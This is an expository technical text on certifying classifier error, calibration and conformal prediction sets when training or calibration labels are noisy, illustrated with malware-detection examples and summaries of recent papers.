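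An efficient tester could therefore detect hidden patterns. Suppose we run the tester on labels that might be coin tosses and, if it accepts, measure its classifier's error on fresh examples. If the labels are coin tosses, the error will be about one half. If they follow a linear rule more often than chance, the tester must either reject or find a classifier with error below one half. But cryptographers have strong reasons to think that some hidden patterns of this kind look random to every fast algorithm. Assuming that learning with errors, the problem related to noisy parity, is hard, Goel and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time tester exists at this noise rate. For statistical query algorithms, they proved a lower bound for testing in this setting that matches the best known lower bounds for learning under adversarial label noise.

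### A certificate about the observed labels

The soundness guarantee covers only error on the observed labels. If an attacker relabels every file between the true boundary and a rival boundary 18 degrees away, all the labels follow the rival. The features are still Gaussian, and the dataset is identical to a noise-free one in which the rival is the true rule. By completeness, the tester will almost certainly accept the dataset and certify a classifier close to the rival. That classifier's error is almost zero on the observed labels but about 10% on the clean labels.

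No tester can distinguish the two situations, because they produce identical data. The team needs evidence from outside the dataset to learn how far the observed labels are from the clean ones.

### Auditing a random sample

The simplest outside evidence comes from experts who check some of the labels. Suppose they check 300 of a team's labels, drawn at random, and find no errors. If a fraction η of all the labels were wrong, the probability of this result would be (1 − η)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% for any η of 1% or more. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of its labels are wrong. If experts check n labels and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on η is approximately 3/n.

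In the running example, 10% of labels are wrong, so an audit of 300 labels would find about 30 errors, which gives an upper bound of about 13% on the noise rate η. If the team also knows that the flips are random and that the true rule is one of its 10⁸ hypotheses, it can use this bound in the earlier direct comparison. With 10,000 files, the certified clean error is 0.72%, compared with 0.58% when the team already knew that η was at most 10%. The audit can fail with probability 5% and the learning step with probability 1%, so the combined confidence is at least 94%.

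The audit requires no noise model. It counts planted errors as well as accidental ones, so it can also put an upper bound on an attacker's budget β. But a bound of 1% still allows 100 wrong labels among 10,000. If an attacker has changed 50 of those 10,000 labels, a random audit of 300 misses all of them about 22% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 labels and finding no errors.

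Rare classes cause a similar problem. If only 1 file in 1,000 is malicious and all the malicious files are labelled "benign", the overall noise rate is 0.1%, and a team that audits 300 files will find no errors about 74% of the time. It would learn almost nothing about how often malware is mislabelled. The team could audit the files under each label separately, but it would still need a large sample to find the mislabelled malware among the many "benign" files.

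The calculation also assumes that the auditors are always right. If each wrong label independently has a 50% chance of being missed, a clean audit of 300 labels supports a bound of about 2% instead of 1%. The team can make that correction only if it knows how often the auditors miss errors. If the auditors consult the same antivirus reports that produced the labels, they may miss every error in those reports, and a larger audit won't help. Auditors who reject correct labels make the dataset look noisier than it is.

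The sample also needs to be secret, because an attacker who knows which 300 labels the team will check can leave those alone and change any of the other 9,700. Even a random sample is predictable if the team draws it with a published random seed. The team should finalize the labels, then draw the sample with fresh randomness, and prevent later changes to the labels.

### Paying for experts where they help most

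A team can use the same idea to build a better dataset. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic combine cheap labels, for example from an AI model, with expensive expert ones. Their method, PAC labelling, guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that at most a fraction ε of the final labels differ from those the expert would have given. The dataset is fixed, and the probability comes only from the method's random sampling.

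Each cheap label comes with an uncertainty score. The method keeps the cheap labels with scores below a cutoff and sends the remaining files to the expert. To choose the cutoff, the method first has the expert label a random sample. For each possible cutoff, it uses this sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the share of the whole dataset that has a wrong cheap label and a score at or below that cutoff. The chosen cutoff is the lowest score at which this bound exceeds ε.

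For example, let ε = 5% and δ = 5%, and suppose the expert checks 1,000 of 10,000 files. Of the checked files, 38 have wrong cheap labels and are in the most confident 60% of the dataset. The estimate is 3.8%, and a standard upper bound is about 4.8%. If including slightly less confident files would push the bound above 5%, the team keeps the cheap labels for that 60% and sends the rest to the expert. The expert then labels about 4,600 files, including the checks, instead of 10,000.

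The proof relies on the fact that the true share of wrong labels can only grow as the cutoff rises, so there is a first score at which it exceeds ε. The method can go wrong only by choosing a cutoff above that score. That requires the confidence bound at that score to be too low, which happens with probability at most δ. The method can therefore compare thousands of cutoffs without widening its bounds to allow for the number of comparisons.

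The guarantee holds even when the uncertainty scores are poor, but the expert then has to label more files. Candès and colleagues tested the method with ε = 5% on several datasets. On ImageNet, where the model's labels alone were wrong 21.7% of the time, PAC labelling avoided about 60% of the expert labels. On headlines that might contain misinformation, with GPT-4o as the model, it avoided only 18%. A simpler rule that accepted the model's label whenever its stated uncertainty was below 10% avoided 50% of the expert labels on the headlines, but 7.1% of the resulting labels were wrong.

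Candès and colleagues compare their method to the risk-limiting audits that officials use to check election results. Like the simple audit, their method treats expert labels as the truth. If the expert would mislabel 2% of the files, the guarantee for clean labels weakens from 5% to 7%.

The errors that remain after PAC labelling are on files where the cheap labeller was confident and wrong, and these files may all belong to one malware family. A team that trains a detector on these labels therefore can't treat the errors as random flips and put 5% into the formulas for random noise. The guarantee supports only the worst-case treatment, with a corruption budget of β = 0.05. With that budget, the limit on clean error for a detector with fixed answers is 10%, even if the expert is always right.

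## Can a learner say how likely one particular prediction is to be right?

Someone deciding whether to delete a file wants to know how likely the detector is to be right about that file. If the detector classifies the file as malicious, it is right with probability p(x), the file's label probability. If it classifies the file as benign, it is right with probability 1 − p(x). Almost every classifier can output an estimate of p(x), but certifying that estimate is much harder, even when every training label is clean.

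### A limit that clean labels don't remove

A confidence interval for p(x) is a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, that the learner computes for each new file from its training data. At 90% confidence, the interval must contain p(x) with probability at least 90%, averaged over training samples and new files, so it may nearly always miss for some kinds of file. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked how short these intervals can be if this guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of files and labels.

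Barber proved that any method with this guarantee must also cover the label itself, written as 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The theorem applies when no single combination of feature values has positive probability, so no two files in a sample look exactly alike. The interval for a new file must then contain that file's label at least 90% of the time, and an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 contains neither 0 nor 1.

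The proof compares two populations. In the coin-flip population, every file has a label probability of 0.5. The listed population consists of a trillion files drawn in advance, each with a label fixed permanently by a single coin toss. All data come from this list, so every file has a label probability of 0 or 1.

If a learner draws 10,000 training files and one new file from the list, the chance that any file appears twice is at most about 1 in 10,000. If no file repeats, the data look just like data from the coin-flip population, because every file is new and has a random label. The learner therefore outputs the same intervals for both populations. In the listed population p(x) equals the label, so the intervals must contain the label 90% of the time. They must therefore also contain the label 90% of the time in the coin-flip population, apart from a tiny difference that disappears as the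 list gets longer.

We can find the minimum average length by changing the list so that each file has its own label probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, instead of a fixed label. These probabilities average 0.5, so the label of a file that appears only once still looks like a coin toss. The intervals must now contain 90% of the drawn probabilities. An interval between 0 and 1 contains such a number with probability equal to its length, so the average length must be at least 0.9, whether the sample has ten thousand files or ten billion.

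The minimum is smaller when the labels are more predictable. The table applies Barber's formula to populations in which every file has the same label probability.

| Label probability of every file | Minimum average length of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

Short intervals can still be uninformative. Suppose a team knows that 1 file in 1,000 is malicious. The label probabilities then average 0.001, so at most 10% of files can have a probability above 0.01. The team could give every file the interval from 0 to 0.01 and meet the 90% guarantee without examining any of them. All the malware might be among the files whose probabilities fall outside the interval.

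Barber also constructed a method whose intervals approach the minimum length if some algorithm can estimate p(x) accurately from enough data, so the bound is close to the true limit. A learner with noisy labels can't do better than the bound, because a learner with clean labels could always flip some of them itself.

### Assumptions that allow shorter intervals

In the listed population, two nearly identical files can have label probabilities of 0 and 1. A smoothness assumption rules this out by limiting how fast the label probability p(x) can change with the features, so the learner can combine the labels of similar files. Barber notes that the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data with two features and about four billion times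 as much with 30.

The team also has to choose the smoothness limit without proof from the data, because a perfectly smooth population and one labeled by coin tosses can produce the same sample. Assuming smoothness is risky in security work, where attackers make malicious programs resemble harmless ones.

A parametric model such as logistic regression assumes more, in this case that each feature shifts the log-odds of "malicious" by a fixed amount. The estimation error is then typically around √(d/n), ignoring constants, or about 0.05 for d = 30 features and n = 10,000 examples. But if the model is wrong, the interval can be narrow and still be far from p(x).

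Repeated files fall outside the theorem, because all copies of a file share one label probability. If a sample contains 1,000 copies of a program, each with an independent clean label, and half of the labels are "malicious", ordinary statistics gives a 90% interval of about 0.47 to 0.53 for that probability, with no assumption about other files. Copied antivirus verdicts don't meet this condition because they are not independent. Yes-or-no features make repeats more likely, but 30 such features allow about a billion combinations, many of which may appear once or never.

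### Calibration is a claim about groups

Calibration requires, for example, that 70% of the files scored 0.7 be malicious. It is easier to achieve because it concerns groups of files. A team can check it on new files with clean labels. If 700 of 1,000 files scored 0.7 are malicious, the true share is within about three percentage points of 70%, with 95% confidence. The check doesn't require a smoothness assumption because different files can receive the same score.

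A detector that scores every file 0.5 is calibrated in both the coin-flip population and the listed population. But each file in the listed population has a definite answer, and the score does not help identify it. Similarly, if 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, a detector that scores every file 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling malicious files from benign ones.

Like average accuracy, calibration depends on the mix of files. An attacker can make a score of 0.05 misleading by sending more of the malware that receives it.

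### Accurate predictions with wrong probabilities

Label noise can harm calibration without much effect on accuracy. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) studies noise whose rate may vary from example to example, with every wrong class equally likely. With two classes, the flip probability must stay below one half.

Most neural networks are trained with cross-entropy loss. With enough data and a flexible enough model, they learn the probabilities of the observed labels. Olmin and Lindsten proved that the most likely class stays the same under this noise, as it does under random flips, but these probabilities are not calibrated for clean labels because the noise makes the model underconfident in the class it predicts. At a flip rate of 20%, a file with a 0.9 probability of being malicious gets a score of 0.74.

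If the team checks calibration with held-out labels that are equally noisy, it will find nothing wrong, because about 74% of the files scored 0.74 will be labeled "malicious", even though 90% of them are malicious.

In a small experiment, Olmin and Lindsten trained networks to separate two rings of points. The network trained on clean labels was 99.2% accurate on clean test data, and the one trained with 20% of labels flipped was 98.4% accurate. The second network's probabilities were visibly less certain across the plane.

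Some researchers instead use "robust" losses, whose best solution stays the same when noise is added. One is mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted probability and the label. But with two classes, its best solution gives a score of 1 when p(x) is at least one half and 0 otherwise, so a remote-control program that is malicious 60% of the time would get a score of 1. Mean absolute error therefore makes the detector overconfident about ambiguous files even when labels are clean, while cross-entropy makes it underconfident when labels are noisy.

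Robust losses don't reliably prevent memorization either. Olmin and Lindsten trained networks on handwritten digits with 30% and 50% label noise. Networks trained with cross-entropy memorized the wrong labels, while those trained with mean absolute error from a random start did not, and stayed accurate on clean test data. But when training with mean absolute error began from a network that had already memorized the noise, the network still overfitted and reached a lower training loss than those trained from a random start. Mean absolute error had seemed robust because training from a random start got stuck before it reached the best fit.

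A team that knows the flip rates can correct the scores or use the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues.

### Mistakes that the training labels hide

Even with a perfect correction for noise, the team cannot tell which predictions are wrong. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with a quantity called regret. For each training example, it compares whether the prediction appears to be a mistake, given the observed label, with whether it really is one, given the clean label. Regret is 1 if the two judgments differ and 0 if they agree.

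If the team judges a prediction by comparing it with the observed label, the judgment is wrong exactly when the label is wrong, whatever the model predicted, because there are only two possible labels. The expected regret for an example therefore equals its posterior flip probability, which is the probability that its label is wrong, given the label and the features.

In the earlier case, half of the files are malicious, 18% of malicious files are labelled "benign" and 2% of benign files are labelled "malicious". Of all files, 9% are malware labelled "benign" and 49% are benign files with the right label. If the team knows only a file's label, the probability that a "benign" label is wrong is 9/58, or 15.5%. For a "malicious" label, it is 1/42, or 2.4%.

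Regret measures how often the observed labels mislead someone who uses them to check individual predictions. It does not measure a detector's quality, because a perfect detector has the same regret as one that calls every file benign.

Nagaraj and colleagues tested this on five clinical datasets. They treated the recorded labels as correct, flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones, and trained models that either ignored the noise or corrected for it with Natarajan and colleagues' method. The table gives their results for logistic regression on 20,334 records in a dataset for predicting mortality. "Hidden mistakes" are wrong predictions that appeared correct because they matched a wrong label.

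| Positive labels flipped | Clean error, noise ignored | Clean error, noise corrected | Regret, either method | Hidden mistakes, noise ignored | Hidden mistakes, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 19.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 17.3% | 5.8% |

At the highest noise level, the correction cut the error from 33.2% to 19.4%, but regret stayed at 19.5%. The correction did reduce the more dangerous part of regret, the mistakes hidden by wrong labels. Most of the misleading labels hid a mistake without the correction, while most made a correct prediction look wrong with it. In a lung cancer dataset with 40% of positive labels flipped, hidden mistakes fell from 23.4% of the records to 11.3%.

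A low noise rate can put many records in doubt. Only positive labels flipped, so any negative label might have been wrong. Even when just 5% of positive labels flipped, more than half of the records in every dataset had a label that could be wrong.

### Retraining on plausible clean datasets

Nagaraj and colleagues find doubtful predictions by training many models on different guesses at the clean data. The procedure requires the share of examples in each class and a noise model, which gives the flip probabilities.

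1. Compute the probability that each observed label is wrong.
2. Flip labels at random with those probabilities to produce one plausible clean dataset. By default, discard it if the share of flipped labels is more than 10% above or below the expected share.
3. Train a model on the dataset and record where its predictions disagree with the dataset's labels.
4. Repeat with new random flips.

An example's ambiguity is the share of rounds in which the prediction and the plausible label disagree. Nagaraj and colleagues proved that ambiguity rises with the noise rate if a model is right more often than not.

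Ambiguity helped with two tasks on records of patients with cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart can't pump enough blood. With 40% of positive labels flipped, dropping the most ambiguous 20% of the training data reduced the clean test error by 14.9% compared with a baseline. With 20% flipped, abstaining on the most ambiguous 40% of test cases reduced the error on the rest by 6.6% compared with abstaining based on the model's confidence. Abstaining by ambiguity also required a cheap noisy label for each test case.

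These results suggest that ambiguity is useful for ranking examples, but it is not the probability that a prediction is wrong, because it can also be high when only the label is doubtful. Suppose a file is certainly malicious, its observed label is "benign", and every retrained model correctly classifies it as malicious. With the flip rates of 18% and 2%, the plausible label stays "benign" in 84.5% of rounds, so the ambiguity is 84.5% even though the prediction is always right.

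Flip probabilities that accounted for the file's features would distinguish these two cases, but computing them requires the file's label probability p(x), which the team can't certify without further assumptions.

Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on a correct noise model. In the clinical tests, they knew the form of the noise because they created it themselves. For real data, they suggest checking the model against noise rates estimated from the dataset, assuming a higher rate to be cautious, or accepting a wider range of plausible datasets.

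If every sample of a malware family is labeled "benign", none of these precautions would reveal the error, because the retrained models will probably call those samples benign too. If all the models do, each sample's ambiguity is about 15.5%, the same as for a harmless file that every model calls benign.

### What a second label reveals

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 different files a score of 0.5. The files may all be ambiguous, each with a 0.5 probability of being labeled malicious, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. Or the uncertainty may be epistemic, because half the files are certainly malicious and half certainly benign but the detector can't tell them apart. With one label per file, the team sees about 500 "malicious" labels and 500 "benign" ones either way, as in the two populations of Barber's proof.

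*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) showed that several independent labels per example can resolve this. The table gives the expected results with two labels per file for ambiguous files, definite files, and a group in which half the files have a label probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1.

| | Ambiguous files | Definite files | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 |
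|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels "malicious" | 250 | 500 | 410 |
| Labels disagree | 500 | 0 | 180 |
| Both labels "benign" | 250 | 500 | 410 |
| Aleatoric part of the variance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Epistemic part of the variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Two independent labels on a file disagree with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is twice the variance of one label. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the average aleatoric variance. In the last column, labels disagree on 18% of files, which gives 0.09. The total variance at a score of 0.5 is 0.25, so the remaining 0.16 is epistemic, which is the variance of the label probabilities among files that the detector treats as identical.

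Two labels per file determine the split but not the full distribution of label probabilities. A group in which 32% of files are certainly malicious, 32% are certainly benign and 36% have a label probability of 0.5 would also produce counts of 410, 180 and 410. Four labels per file can distinguish this group from the one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, because all four agree on 68.5% of the files in this group and 65.6% in the other.

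Ahdritz and colleagues turn this into a stronger form of calibration. The detector outputs a mixture rather than a single score, such as "half of the files like this have probability 0.9 and half have 0.1". It has higher-order calibration if the real label probabilities of all files with that output follow the same mixture. They proved that the detector's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty of those files, whatever the distribution of the data. This is still a group average, so an individual file may be more or less ambiguous.

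A second label also allows intervals shorter than Barber's minimum. Suppose a million files all have a label probability of 0.5, and each has two independent clean labels. With 99% confidence, the measured disagreement rate is within 0.17 percentage points of 50%, so the label probabilities have a variance below about 0.0008. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 90% of the files then have a label probability within about 0.09 of the mean, which gives an interval from 0.41 to 0.59, with a length of 0.18. With one label per file, no distribution-free method can achieve an average length below 0.9.

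### What repeated labels cost

With k labels per example, a detector can only match the observed pattern of labels. Ahdritz and colleagues proved that the resulting mixture approaches the true one as k grows, with an error of at most 1/√k for two classes, or 0.1 at k = 100. Some purposes need far fewer labels, and estimating the variance needs only two per example.

The number of examples also matters. To estimate the pattern of labels within ε, in a standard measure of distance between mixtures, the theorem asks for

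N ≥ 2(S ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples in each group of files with the same output. S is the number of possible label counts, which is k + 1 for two classes. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 5,348 files for k = 2 and 9,784 for k = 10. With ten malware families instead of two classes, ten labels per file can produce 92,378 different counts, and the requirement rises to about 51 million files.

Estimating only the aleatoric variance takes fewer labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, two labels on each of 1,060 files are enough to measure the disagreement rate within five percentage points, and so the variance within 0.025, with 99% confidence.

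Ahdritz and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 small photographs, each with at least 50 labels from different people. They used half of the photographs to calibrate an ordinary image classifier and half to test it. Its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as k increased, and using more than two labels per photograph clearly helped. The photographs with the most epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in close-up, and people recognised them easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous images on which people disagreed.

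Repeated labels are not available for every task. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen only once per patient. A security team has the same problem if the label records whether a particular installation led to a break-in. It could ask two analysts for their opinions, but it would learn about the spread of expert opinion, not about the outcome.

The labels must also be independent draws from the distribution that the team wants to learn about. Suppose every file has a definite answer, half are malicious, and each label is wrong 10% of the time. Two labels then disagree on 18% of the files, as in the last column of the table, but here the 0.09 comes entirely from labelling errors. A team can correct for this only if it knows the noise rate. If the labellers copy each other, disagreements disappear and ambiguous files look definite.

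### Can an ensemble make the same split from single labels?

Many methods are meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using data with one label per example. An ensemble method trains several models and compares their scores for a new file. The uncertainty counts as aleatoric if all the models give 0.5, and as epistemic if half give 0 and half give 1. Bayesian methods make a similar comparison across a weighted collection of models.

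Ahdritz and colleagues object that these splits often have no proven connection to the real label probabilities. If the 1,000 files in the example have definite answers but every model in the ensemble learns only the group's average, all the models will give 0.5. The ensemble will then report aleatoric uncertainty, although none is present.

The usual defence of Bayesian methods is a consistency theorem. If one of the models the learner considers matches the true label probabilities, and the learner can do the Bayesian calculation, the weights it gives the models concentrate on the true one as the data grow. Ahdritz and colleagues answer that it is often difficult or impossible to check the first condition, or to do the calculation for large and flexible models.

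The theorem makes a Bayesian split defensible for a team with good reason to trust its model, just as a parametric model can justify a short confidence interval. The split then depends on the model being right, which single labels can't confirm. An ensemble may also be useful for ranking files even if its split isn't valid, as the abstention results of Nagaraj and colleagues suggest for a related method.

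A team that can get second labels for some files can test the split directly. For example, if an ensemble estimates an average aleatoric variance of 0.05 for a large group of files, but two independent labels disagree on 18% of them, the estimate is too low by about 0.04.

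## Do prediction sets still contain the true label when the calibration labels are noisy?

A team that can't certify how likely a file is to be malicious can still certify a set of candidate labels. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators introduced in the 1990s, turns any classifier's scores into sets that contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of files and labels. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though the sets will be large. But the method needs a sample of correctly labelled files, and a security team may have only noisy labels.

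### Calibrating with ten files

The most common version, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled data into two parts. The team trains a classifier on one part and uses the other, the calibration data, to measure how badly the classifier fits labels it hasn't seen. Suppose the classifier sorts files into benign, ransomware and spyware, and the team wants 80% coverage (α = 0.2) using ten calibration files.

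1. Give each calibration file a score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the file's label.
2. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the threshold is the ninth smallest score.
3. For a new file, compute the score of every possible label, and put a label in the set if its score is no higher than the threshold.

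Suppose the ten scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.18, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85. The ninth is 0.70, so a prediction set contains every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the classifier gives a new file probabilities of 0.45 for ransomware, 0.35 for spyware and 0.20 for benign, the set is {ransomware, spyware}.

The guarantee holds because the ten calibration files and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the score of the new file's true label is therefore equally likely to have any of the eleven ranks. The set contains that label if its score ranks ninth or lower, which has probability 9/11, or about 82%. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, 2024) notes that this holds for any classifier, including one trained on noisy labels, but the calibration labels must be correct.

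Coverage is an average over new files, so the set {ransomware, spyware} doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of containing the true label. For example, a set with all three labels always contains the true label, and an empty set never does.

The guarantee also averages over calibration samples, so the threshold from any one sample may cover less than 80% of new files. With only ten calibration files, this happens 38% of the time. With 1,000, coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

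### Why random errors usually enlarge the sets

One wrong label among the ten can move the threshold in either direction. In the second row of the table, a ransomware file that the classifier recognised easily is mislabelled "benign", so its score rises from 0.04 to 0.99. In the third row, a spyware file that the classifier took for benign is also mislabelled "benign". The label agrees with the classifier's mistake, so the score falls from 0.70 to 0.35.

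| Calibration labels | Ninth smallest score | Set for the new file |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.70 | Ransomware, spyware |
| Easy ransomware file labelled "benign" | 0.85 | All three labels |
| Misjudged spyware file labelled "benign" | 0.45 | Empty |

If the classifier is accurate and label errors are random, most errors fall on files it classifies correctly, and the prediction sets grow. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise. If, for every threshold, noise does not increase the share of scores below it, then sets calibrated on noisy labels still contain the clean label with probability at least 1 − α.

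One experiment tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by about 50 people. The majority vote served as the clean label, and a single person's label, which differed from the majority on about 5% of the photographs, served as the noisy one. With a target of 90%, calibrating on the majority labels gave 90% coverage. Calibrating on the single labels gave about 93% but produced larger sets, such as {cat, dog} for a photograph of a cat.

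The preprint concluded that correcting for label noise is unnecessary unless the noise or the data are pathological. The journal version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), limits this claim to noise that makes labels more variable. For uniform noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the others, it proves that coverage stays above the target if the classifier ranks the labels in the right order for every file. It also proves that coverage exceeds the target by at most the noise rate η plus 1/(n + 1).

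The same work extends the result to files with several correct labels, such as a program that both steals passwords and sends spam. For these files, a team may prefer to limit the average share of correct labels that the set misses. Einbinder and colleagues tested this on photographs that each show several objects, where volunteers missed or wrongly added about 1.75 labels per image. After calibration on 105 of these photographs, the share of missed labels, measured against the reference labels, stayed within the chosen limits.

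### Errors that hide a rare class

In another experiment, the 2022 preprint used artificial data with ten classes and changed 5% of the training and calibration labels. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other classes, coverage rose from 90% to about 94%. When labels from the rarest classes were changed to the most common one, coverage fell below 90%. The fall was smaller with a score that adds up the probabilities of all the labels ranked above the candidate.

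Einbinder and colleagues also proved that, for any noise that changes how common the labels are, some score function gives lower coverage with noisy calibration labels than with clean ones. This function assigns 0 to every label that the noise makes more common and 1 to the rest. For example, if 12% of files are malicious and a third of those are mislabeled "benign", the score is 0 for "benign" and 1 for "malicious", whatever the file looks like.

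With clean labels and a target of 90%, only 88% of the calibration scores are 0, so the threshold is 1 and every set contains both labels. With the noisy labels, 92% of the scores are 0, so the threshold drops to 0 and every file gets the set {benign}. Coverage falls to 88% because the sets omit the true label of every malicious file.

Nobody would choose that score on purpose, but a detector that has seen little malware can come close to it. If the only errors are malicious files labelled "benign", and they strike malicious files at random, then

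clean coverage − observed coverage = (share of files mislabelled) × (M − B),

where M is the probability that a malicious file's set contains "malicious", and B is the probability that it contains "benign". In the example this is 4% × (0 − 1), or −4 percentage points. Coverage therefore falls when the sets for malicious files contain the wrong label more often than the right one. Sesia gives a general version of this condition. If errors depend only on the clean label, coverage holds as long as, at every threshold, files of each class are at least as likely to have their own label in the set as any particular wrong one.

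Attack detection tends to violate this condition, because attacks are rare and the usual labeling error is to miss one. Average coverage also shows little of the damage. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, giving every file the set {benign} achieves 99.9% coverage. Flipping malicious labels can therefore lower average coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if it removes "malicious" from the set of every malicious file.

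A team can instead calibrate each label separately, using only the files that carry it, so that the guarantee applies to malicious files on their own. How well this works depends on the errors:

- If a random third of malicious files have the label "benign", the rest are still a fair sample of malware, and coverage of malware holds.
- If the mislabelled files are the disguised ones, the rest are too easy. Suppose disguised programs make up a quarter of malware and all have the label "benign". A threshold that covers 95% of the other malware may cover none of the disguised programs, which leaves 71% coverage of malware overall.
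- If many benign files have the label "malicious", they swamp the calibration sample. In the earlier example with 20% random flips and 1 malicious file in 1,000, only 0.4% of the files labelled "malicious" were malware. Covering 95% of files with that label puts "malicious" into about 95% of all sets.

### A margin for noise of bounded size

A simple argument limits the harm from any random noise, including noise that depends on a file's features. Imagine that the new file also has an observed label, produced in the same way as the calibration labels. Conformal prediction covers this observed label with probability at least 1 − α. The clean label differs from it with probability η, so the set contains the clean label with probability at least 1 − α − η. To guarantee 1 − α, the team must therefore calibrate at the smaller level

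α′ = α − η.

For 90% coverage with 5% of labels wrong, that means calibrating as if the target were 95%.

The 2022 preprint gives this correction as α′ = α + ηn/(n + 1), where η is the bound on the noise. The journal version keeps the plus sign and doubles the added term. The plus sign must be a mistake, because a larger α gives smaller sets and less coverage. The argument above shows that the doubling is unnecessary when the files are independent draws.

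The margin of η can't be smaller in general. Einbinder and colleagues wrote a procedure that repeatedly changes the calibration label that would lower the threshold most. After it changed 5% of the labels, coverage fell from 90% to about 85%, the lowest the argument allows. An attacker with access to the calibration labels could do the same. Certifying individual predictions against an attacker requires other methods.

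The correction is useless once the noise rate reaches α. In the running example, 10% of labels are wrong, so a team that wants 90% coverage would have to calibrate for 100%, and every set would contain every label. Einbinder and colleagues warn that the noise level is also hard to estimate without clean labels.

### Recovering the clean scores

A team that knows how the label errors arise need not assume the worst case. In *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025) start with uniform noise over K labels. With probability λ, a file's label is replaced with one drawn uniformly at random from all K, including the correct one. The noise rate η is then λ(K − 1)/K, which is 18% for ten malware families and λ = 0.2.

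For any threshold q, let F_clean(q) be the share of files whose clean label has a score of at most q. This is the coverage the team wants to know. Let F_observed(q) be the same share for observed labels, and F_random(q) for labels drawn at random. An observed label is the clean one with probability 1 − λ and a random one with probability λ, so

F_observed(q) = (1 − λ)F_clean(q) + λF_random(q).

The team can measure F_observed on its calibration data. F_random needs no labels, because a random label falls in a set of size k with probability k/K, so F_random is the average set size divided by K. Solving for the unknown gives

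F_clean(q) = [F_observed(q) − λF_random(q)] / (1 − λ).

Suppose that, at some threshold, the sets contain 76% of the observed labels and include two of the ten families on average. With λ = 0.2, the clean coverage is (0.76 − 0.2 × 0.2)/0.8 = 90%. The team should accept this threshold even though the sets miss 24% of the observed labels, because most of the missed labels are wrong.

Ordinary calibration requires the sets to cover 90% of the observed labels. Only 80% of those labels are sure to be clean, so even sets that always contain the clean label must also cover half of the remaining 20%, which are random. To do that, they must contain half of all the families on average. Penso and colleagues found this on three image collections with λ = 0.2 and a target of 90%. The table gives average set sizes for the same score as in the ten-file example.

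| Calibration | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Noisy labels, no correction | 5.1 | 50.1 | 501.3 |
| Noisy labels, corrected | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Corrected, with a margin for sampling error | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The uncorrected sets covered the clean label more than 99% of the time, so they were valid in every case. But a set of 501 candidate labels is too large to be useful, so describing it as "robust to label noise" overstates its value.

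### What a finite-sample guarantee costs

The corrected threshold relies on measured shares, which vary from sample to sample. To guarantee coverage of 1 − α, the team adds a margin Δ to its target. Penso and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample,

Δ = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × √(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

is enough. The proof uses a classical inequality that bounds the error in a measured distribution at all thresholds at once, so the team can search through thresholds without paying for the search. With 5,000 files, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and a team that wants 90% must aim for 94.3%.

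Two earlier methods, by Sesia and colleagues and by Clarkson and colleagues, make the same correction, but their margins grow with the number of classes. For 25,000 ImageNet photographs and λ = 0.2, Penso and colleagues calculated margins of 46.6 percentage points for Sesia's method, 17.7 for Clarkson's and 1.9 for their own. Adding more than ten points to a 90% target takes it past 100%, so both earlier methods put all 1,000 labels into every set. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, all three methods gave sets of about 1.1 labels.

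The two earlier guarantees hold on average over calibration samples, as in ordinary conformal prediction, while the newer one holds for nearly every individual calibration sample. All three seem too cautious. With no margin, clean coverage was between 89.9% and 90.0% on the three datasets in the table, though it was 89.3% on a fourth dataset with 200 classes.

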